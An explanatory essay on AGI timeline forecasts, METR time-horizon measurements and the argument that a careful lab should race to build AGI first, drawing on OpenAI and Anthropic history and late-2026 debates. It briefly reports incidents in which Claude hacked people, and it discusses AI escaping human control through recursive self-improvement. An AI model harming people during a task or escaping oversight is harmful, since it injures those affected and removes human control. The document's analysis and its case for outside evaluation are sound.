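# How the belief that AGI is near is used to justify racing to build it and to promise sweeping benefits

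## What insiders mean by "AGI is near" and how their forecasts have fared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. No system does this yet, but many of the people building AI expect one that will within a few years, including the heads of the best-known frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an influential scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, noted in April 2025 that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. People in the field call such a forecast a timeline, and say that someone who expects AGI soon has "short timelines".

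Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in virtually every field. People who expect it soon after AGI usually expect it to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces more capable AI. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for a system much more capable than its developers, so the date of AGI matters for safety as well as for business.

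### A date, a level and a speed

"AGI is near" combines claims about when AGI will arrive, how capable it will be, and how quickly the consequences will follow. A person can accept one of these claims without the others, and arguments about timelines often go wrong because the two sides are disputing different claims.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" and defines it in more detail than most. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats the definition from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Powerful AI is a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use every tool a remote worker has, with more skill than the most capable humans, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but it can run robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions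 of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This is a good deal more than AGI in the ordinary sense, which a single copy working at human speed would satisfy.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, defines several milestones in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). An Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Any of these might be called AGI in conversation, but a company with an Automated Coder could still need people to decide which experiments to run.

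People also disagree about how fast things would change after AGI arrives. In an intelligence explosion, an idea the economics writer Noah Smith traces to I. J. Good, AI improves itself faster as it gets smarter, until past some threshold the improvement is almost instantaneous. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that this is the right thing to argue about, but reports that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco centres on it. Others expect slower change. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. On that view, very smart systems could exist for some time before the economy looks much different. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026),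 a log of AI predictions in the press, records Bill Gates telling people in October to prepare for twenty years of "tumultuous" disruption.

People draw at least four conclusions from the forecast that AGI is near. Some reason that if somebody is going to build it soon anyway, a careful lab should build it first. Many expect decades of scientific and medical progress within a few years of its arrival, and some of them argue that delay means losing lives AI would have saved. Others, increasingly in 2026, start from the same dates and conclude that development must slow down. A forecast cannot by itself support both hurrying and slowing down, so these conclusions must also depend heavily on other premises about rivals, how quickly discoveries reach patients, and the odds that alignment fails.

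### What the heads of the labs predicted

Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, have all made public forecasts with dates. Legg gave his in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Altman gave his in the essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024). Amodei's most recent forecast is in his *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an undated essay written after April 2026. The Verge reported Hassabis's latest in October 2026.

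| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Period it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | October 2023 | Even odds of AGI by 2028 | Up to 2028 |
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Roughly 2030 to 2035 |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI "as early as 2026" | 2026 or any later year |
| Heads of the three labs, in Kokotajlo and colleagues | By April 2025 | AGI within five years | Up to early 2030 |
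| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI perhaps one to two years away, perhaps considerably further | 2027 or any later year |
| Amodei | After April 2026 | Powerful AI likely if scaling laws hold "a year or two longer" | About 2027 to 2028 |
| Hassabis, in AI Forecast Ledger | October 2026 | AGI two to three years away | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

None of these forecasts has failed outright, and their wording is much of the reason. "As early as 2026" gives an earliest date but no latest one, so nothing that happens in 2026 could refute it. The models of December 2026 can still be compared with Amodei's own list. They prove theorems that mathematicians had left open, and they write most of the code at the major AI companies. But they do not outdo the most capable humans at everything a person can do on a computer, and they remain weak at work that calls for judgment. Powerful AI as Amodei defines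 it has not arrived, and anyone who expected it in 2026 was too early.

Amodei's target date has also stayed a year or two away, even though more than a year has passed. That pattern deserves some suspicion, but less than it would if the technology had not improved. In the January essay, Amodei concedes that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines, but also says there is "a strong chance" that powerful AI comes very soon. He bases the second claim on the scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. Scaling laws can support a forecast of steady improvement, but the dates depend on the point on the curve at which a system matches a Nobel laureate, and the laws don't identify that point.

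Hassabis's record shows the opposite pattern. His forecast of AGI within five years of April 2025 is compatible with his forecast of two to three years from October 2026, and the time remaining has shrunk at least as fast as time has passed. But he gives no test for "AGI", so people could dispute whether it has arrived. Altman's forecast covers such a wide window, and describes its target so loosely, that it will be hard to score even in 2035. OpenAI's aim has meanwhile moved beyond AGI. As Kokotajlo and colleagues note, Altman wrote in January 2025 of pursuing "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Legg's forecast is the clearest of these because it gives a probability and a year, but a single forecast at even odds scores the same whether or not the event happens.

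### METR's time horizons

Most forecasters turn to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, when they want something measurable. Its best-known metric, the time horizon, rates a model by how long a skilled human would need for the tasks it can do.

The procedure runs as follows. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of self-contained tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task, six times over. METR fits a curve to the results, giving the chance of success for a task of human length *t*. One way to write the curve is

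P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The same two numbers fix every other reliability level. With β equal to 1, for instance, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed four times in five only on tasks of just under seven hours.

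A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The model's chance of success also varies by task, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

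When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the horizon of OpenAI's o3, a leading model, was about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

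The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The data are especially weak for long tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the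 early progress somewhat less impressive, but it cannot explain the growth since 2025, because the leading models were already past that range by then.

A larger question is whether the tasks resemble real work. Writing for METR (2026) in January, one of the original paper's main authors warned against several common inferences. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Some jobs are worth handing over only at success rates of 98% or more, and doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the labs' own figures to compare the length of task that models complete inside OpenAI and Google, at 80% success, with estimates extrapolated from METR's measure. The extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long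 for Google. A gap in length is unsurprising, since METR's tasks are tidier than a research lab's. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Four months of data from one company is thin evidence, but it bears on the growth rate, the part of METR's case that has survived every other check.

Those who bet against fast progress on METR's tasks have still fared poorly. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a leading horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January forecast, which may turn out to have been more accurate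 than Cotra came to think. The comparison is rough, because the November figure comes from a harder task set.

### Where the models still fall short

METR's November tests also covered work that a program can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The suggested explanation is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It works less well for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

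METR chose tasks of this kind because they bear on the automation of AI research, which recursive self-improvement requires. Newsroom America also cites the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. But he said that a fuller understanding will take much more research.

### The forecasts of November 2026

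Several well-known forecasters still shortened their timelines that autumn. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

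The biggest reason was METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November. The group then tried half a dozen methods. A straight-line extension of the recent trend in "research taste" (roughly, the skill of choosing good experiments) gave July or September 2027. Extending staff's self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

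The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods start from the same estimate or from self-reports by Anthropic's staff. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In the median run of the full model, AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's staff not finding any AI-designed evaluation useful. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they worked in haste and say they reached no strong conclusions about why their earlier model went wrong.

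Their dates have also shifted considerably. *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely year, with medians somewhat later. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, a lesser milestone, was late 2029; AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. By November the group expected the greater milestone in 2027. Forecasters should revise their views on new evidence, but swings this large suggest that the evidence does not firmly support any particular year. METR had pointed out in its January post that a single poorly known parameter could move the model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

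Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind drew attention because he had been a prominent doubter. On an undated episode of the Limitless Podcast, he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, and earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to at least match the best experts in every field by 2030. He points to how quickly AI has advanced in fields with checkable answers, especially mathematics, and expects AI research to follow the same pattern. He argues that automating this research would compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

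In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, Patel repeats that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. His forecast therefore holds only if AI research is an exception, a field where models can excel before they can hold down an ordinary office job. Much of AI research does have checkable results, since researchers can train a model and see whether it scores better. But METR's tests suggest that models lack the ability to decide what to try.

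Some forecasts are even shorter. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would arrive within a year. He was speaking as a private citizen.

Ege Erdil remains the best-known holdout, though his differences with the other forecasters have narrowed. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo released on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution from the 2025 interview helps explain the gap. On that view, if intelligence is one input among many, making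 more of it runs into shortages of the others. Patel and Kokotajlo can reply that AI research happens mostly inside a computer, where fewer of those other inputs matter. That reply supports an early date for a superhuman researcher better than it supports one for automating the whole economy, so the two camps' dates conflict less than they seem to.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that a 20% chance and a 50% chance are not so far apart for an event this large, and that society needs a plan either way. They differ more clearly about the coming year. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

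## The argument that a careful lab should build it first

Several frontier labs began with people who thought AGI was dangerous and decided to build it anyway. No lab has published the reasoning in quite this form, but it rests on six premises:

1. AGI is coming soon.
2. Someone will build it whatever we do.
3. Who builds it affects how well it goes.
4. We are more careful than whoever would take our place.
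5. To influence safety, we have to be at the frontier.
6. Our taking part removes more risk than it adds.

The argument depends most on its last premise. A lab can satisfy all the others and still make the world more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the lab stays out. If it takes part, it has a 25% chance of building AGI first, and its system would carry a 15% risk. Its example also makes its rivals slightly more careful, which lowers their risk to 19%. The overall risk is then 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 19% = 18%, down from 20%. But an extra competitor also makes everyone hurry. If that adds three percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 21%, and the world would have been safer without the lab, even though it is the most careful one in the race.

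### What a near date adds

Who builds AGI could matter, and one builder could be more careful than another, whether AGI is two years away or fifty. The claim that someone will build it "whatever we do" depends much more on the date. Governments would have time over fifty years to set up regulators, negotiate treaties and change their minds, so the claim is a bold prediction about politics. It looks like a far safer prediction if AGI is two years away, because most of those institutions could not be ready in time.

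A near date strengthens the fifth premise in the same way. Someone who wants to make AI safer could do research at a university, write technical standards or train future regulators. These routes are slow, and if AGI arrives in 2028, a person who starts on one now will probably finish too late. A job at a frontier lab then starts to look like the only way to help in time.

But a near date also gives some support to the case against joining the race. If AGI is two years off, the companies that could build it are few and already known, which makes them easier to restrain than unknown builders decades from now. Speeding up AGI also takes away a larger share of the time left for safety research. If a lab's participation brings AGI forward by six months, it removes 2.5% of that time when AGI is 20 years away, but 25% when it is two years away. People who cite short timelines as a reason to join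 the race rarely mention this loss, though it directly affects whether a lab removes more risk than it adds.

### The founding of the labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind's success was probably one of the main reasons OpenAI was founded, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*.

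*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that show an early form of this argument. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He did not say when he expected AI to be developed, and he gave no argument for either claim. A month later he proposed a mission "to create the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement".

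OpenAI launched that December. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and OpenAI raised the founding staff's salaries by $100,000 each the next day. Musk told the team that they were badly outgunned, "but we have right on our side". In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" within two or three years might not pass 50% but would likely pass 10%. He added that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and he therefore urged his colleagues to do "whatever it takes" to hire the best people. In a race to AGI, that rule leads each lab to think its rivals are closer than they are, though it may be sound in ordinary business.

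In January 2016, within weeks of OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court record wrote to Musk that giving AI away as open source would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, answered that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. His answer addressed the worry about openness, but not whether a well-funded new competitor would make DeepMind more careful or less.

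The founders soon distrusted one another as well. In September 2017, while they were negotiating a new corporate structure, Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", but said that the terms Musk wanted would let him become a dictator too. They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. Musk replied that he had had enough. According to the account OpenAI published during the litigation, he left in 2018 and started a rival lab, xAI, in March 2023.

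In its Charter, also from 2018, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise fits the argument, because a lab that only wants someone careful to build AGI should be content for a careful rival to win. But OpenAI decides which rivals are value-aligned, so it can easily avoid keeping the promise. On the forecasts of late 2026, more than one competitor arguably meets the timing condition, and OpenAI has not stopped competing with any of them. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new statement of principles omits the promise, although the Charter still contained it in June.

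Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of them had worked out the scaling laws and led the training of GPT-3, so they had already helped to bring AGI closer. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest statement any lab has made of why safety research needs the most capable models. Transformative AI might arrive "in the coming decade", and nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave well. The company gave four reasons for studying this on the largest models:

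- Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles with less human feedback.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

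Anthropic admitted that this created "a difficult trade-off". Safety-minded research could make dangerous technology arrive sooner, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. At first the company leaned towards caution. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for research, and started deploying it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

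The document also describes three possible worlds. In the optimistic one, existing safety methods are largely sufficient, and what Anthropic does matters less. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but hard work can prevent it, and this is where Anthropic expects to contribute most. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make such systems safe, and Anthropic's job is to prove it and raise the alarm so that the world does not build them. The company committed to a demanding standard, which is to act as though the pessimistic case might be true until it had good evidence otherwise. The case for building depends on which of these worlds is the real one.

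In *Anthropic*, a set of notes from April 2023, Matuschak objected that the document did not discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs, or the incentives of founders, funders and staff, all of which would push towards acceleration. Matuschak also quoted Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, who thought the plan came down to "we are the good guys". Habryka did not consider the plan doomed, but without trust in Anthropic's leadership, he saw the company as just another player in an arms race.

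OpenAI makes the same argument about research in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, reporting that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. The argument works equally well for any lab that already has such models.

### What the founders' distrust shows

Altman and Musk did not want Google to build AGI first. Amodei and his colleagues then left OpenAI to start their own lab, and by 2023 Musk had done the same. Most of these founders could have been right, because OpenAI might have been more careful than DeepMind, and Anthropic more careful than OpenAI. People who leave a lab also know it well, so their departure is some evidence about how it operates.

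The pattern does show how easily founders come to believe they are the careful ones. If nearly every new lab starts with this belief, it is weak evidence that any particular lab is careful. A lab's care at its founding is also a poor guide to its care ten years later. In 2015 Altman proposed that a nonprofit should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Musk warned in an email, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), that the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". A lab that needs that much money has to satisfy investors or customers, however sincere its founders are. For the argument to hold, the lab must still be the more careful one when AGI arrives, which is also when the pressure on it will be strongest.

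The phrase "whoever would take our place" also wrongly suggests that the number of labs is fixed, so that a careful lab keeps a careless one out. Each new lab added a competitor, since DeepMind stayed in the field when OpenAI entered, and OpenAI stayed when Anthropic entered. A careful person who takes an existing job at a lab may well displace someone less careful, but a careful group that starts a company mostly adds to the field.

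### Finishing first and being at the frontier

The argument for taking part has two versions. In one, a careful lab should build AGI first. To do this safely, it needs a lead over its rivals and must use it well, for instance by pausing at the most capable system it can still control and using that system for alignment research. In the other, a careful lab only has to be among the leaders, where it can study the best models, demonstrate responsible practice and be heard by governments.

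Amodei says that Anthropic's strategy, the "race to the top", is the second of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says the phrase means leading by example so that competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices, not rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few candidates have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He describes similar effects among customers and in the media.

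He also concedes the main drawback. The race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. So the case for being near the front does not automatically justify being first. Moving from third place to first would have to bring enough extra influence to make up for speeding up the field.

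Some outsiders think Anthropic is trying to finish first. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a 2025 forum post, summarised the strategy as keeping "a seat at the table" while racing to roughly human-level AI that could help with alignment research. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous critic CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it is racing as fast as possible to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will then use its lead to work on alignment before going further. CA23 expects that lead to be under a month. If so, finishing first would not achieve its purpose, because a month is very little time to solve a problem that years of work have not solved.

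Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to the summer of 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how the company gradually went from needing access to frontier models to having a reason to build them first. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually staff came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Each step made sense to people who trusted Anthropic more than its competitors, but Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it seemed to take to justify any decision that might lose the company its position.

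Zarkesh thinks this also affects how Anthropic sees its rivals. If staff justify racing on the grounds that other labs are less trustworthy, those who start to trust the other labs have to wonder whether their own work is doing harm. That gives them a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, and of Altman in particular. David Tan has modelled a related effect, the extra motive to deploy before a less safe rival, under the name "saviour premium". Zarkesh has unusually good access to the culture at Anthropic, but one person's account after leaving can't establish how common this reasoning is. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) reaches a similar view from outside the company, arguing that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

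### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

The most detailed public argument over whether Anthropic lives up to its strategy took place on X in October 2026. The press had obtained a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices, and the company tried to answer the backlash. On 19 October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that Anthropic still was not engaging with the central issue. Amodei replied at length two days later, according to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026).

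*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), includes Calvin's list of nine complaints and Amodei's answers. The answers fall into three groups.

| What Calvin criticised | How Amodei answered |
|---|---|
| A team designing custom chips; $500 billion in computing deals; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research | This is ordinary business, and it came before his call to slow the frontier |
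| A new safety policy without the old unilateral commitments to slow or stop; a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules for models used inside the company | The company needed the flexibility |
| A letter to Congress blaming a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked people; the remark "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill, which would override parts of state law | The company could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

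Amodei's reply about ordinary business is his weakest. Chips, computing deals and automated research are how a lab accelerates the field, so they should be central to any estimate of the risk it adds. That risk is the same whether they came before or after his essay on slowing down. The remark about second place is awkward because it fits a plan to finish first much better than the race to the top that Amodei describes, in which a company behind the leader still has influence.

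His case is stronger on what Anthropic has given up. He lists nine choices from the past year that he says cost the company commercially and made AI safer. The clearest sacrifice was holding back its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at hacking. Anthropic had them in February but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei estimates that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also cites biological safeguards so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic, as Constantin reports.

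The other choices were the company's support for export controls and for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety; its refusal to sell to companies based in China; its clash with the US Department of War; its detailed published reports on models; the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*; and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei adds that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

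Holding back Mythos and blocking biological misuse are evidence that Anthropic is careful with its own models, but much weaker evidence that its presence makes the whole field safer. SB 53 is better evidence of that, because the law also binds Anthropic's competitors, whichever lab is ahead. But the draft bill counts against Anthropic for the same reason, since a leading lab that can strengthen the rules for everyone can also weaken them.

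Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were real and substantial, though he suspects that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. He concludes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation needs. He thinks Anthropic does very well if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they are not. These two cases match the intermediate and pessimistic scenarios in *Core views*. Someone who believes the first has good reason to want a careful lab at the frontier, but someone who believes the second should want nobody there, however well Anthropic has behaved.

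### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of critics led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories point out that Anthropic itself warns that self-improving AI could escape human control and put too much power in a few hands, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and they conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

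The list is an impressive but odd mix of names. It includes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the founder of the campaign group PauseAI. It also includes Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development known online as Beff Jezos, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. They have different views on what should happen instead. Their agreement shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it is weak evidence about whether AI would be safer without the company.

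The critics' best evidence comes from the company's own statements and figures. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites a stock market filing in which Anthropic reports that Claude writes over 90% of the company's code and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. The physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says Anthropic describes self-improvement to investors as a "competitive advantage" while its executives warn the public about it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace also supports the critics. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted that estimate with Amodei's calls to slow down. Anthropic's pace is not the pace of the whole field, but Zarkesh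 says it affects other developers, because competitors feel pressure to match its work on self-improvement and Chinese developers train on its models' outputs.

Anthropic's defenders can reasonably reply that the argument for taking part depends on whether Anthropic is safer than the alternatives, not on whether it is "a safe AI company". If Anthropic stopped, its customers and most of its researchers would probably go to OpenAI, Google or xAI, and the statement does not address what would happen then. Amodei argues that stopping is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and he believes safe development is possible. He says the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

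The two sides are closer on policy than their language suggests. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants Anthropic to stop its drive for recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for a law requiring competitors to do the same. Amodei now proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. They disagree over whether Anthropic should stop before the law applies to its rivals. The answer depends almost entirely on the old question of whether someone else will build AGI regardless of what one lab decides.

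Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, challenges that premise in a different way. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), posted as So8res, he does not claim to know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances. This is a fair demand. In 2015 Altman could plausibly treat the race as something he could not prevent, but a company that raised more than $81 billion in a public offering, and whose draft bills reach Congress, has some power over whether the race continues.

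### Evidence that a lab's presence lowers risk

The most useful evidence on whether a lab removes more risk than it adds would show how the lab changed what its competitors did. The lab's good intentions and large sacrifices are not enough to decide the question.

One promising case is embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei called for them in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to having them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups, including METR. If OpenAI was copying Anthropic, a safety practice spread between bitter rivals in about two months, which is fast enough to matter even if AGI is very near. But the White House had also brokered an accord encouraging such steps across the industry, and OpenAI may have acted for that reason or on its own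 initiative. Testimony from the people who made the decision would help show which explanation is right. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

Embedded evaluators also weaken the claim that influence requires building frontier models. METR doesn't train any, but its staff now study the most capable systems from inside the labs. That access is less secure than owning a model because it depends on the labs' permission. If laws made it permanent, much of the research case in *Core views* would no longer be a reason for a safety-minded group to run its own frontier lab.

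A fair test of Anthropic's influence would count the bad practices its competitors copy as well as the good ones. If they adopt its evaluators but also follow it in dropping firm commitments to pause, it has influenced them, but the net effect is unclear. Outside measurements of how fast research is accelerating at every major lab, and of how well the labs' models behave under identical tests, would also help. If Anthropic's models behaved better and its rivals sped up no more than they would have anyway, the case for its presence would be strong. Nobody can observe what the rivals would have done without Anthropic, but their behaviour just after it speeds up or slows down offers a clue.

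Such a test may already be under way. Zarkesh reports that Anthropic has delayed its next major training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If its competitors slow down too, Anthropic will have good evidence that it can influence them, and its claim that AGI is coming regardless of what Anthropic does will be much weaker. If they use the delay to overtake it, AGI will look harder to stop, and leading by example will look less effective.

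## A game-theory model of labs that each think themselves safest

A lab that holds back a dangerous system makes the world safer only if its rivals don't deploy something worse. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) works out what two rational players do when each is sure that the other will deploy. Tan, a finance academic, writes mainly about countries, chiefly the United States and China. But he also cites Amodei, Altman and Musk as people who race because they trust themselves more than their rivals, and the same algebra applies to companies.

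### How the size of the catastrophe drops out

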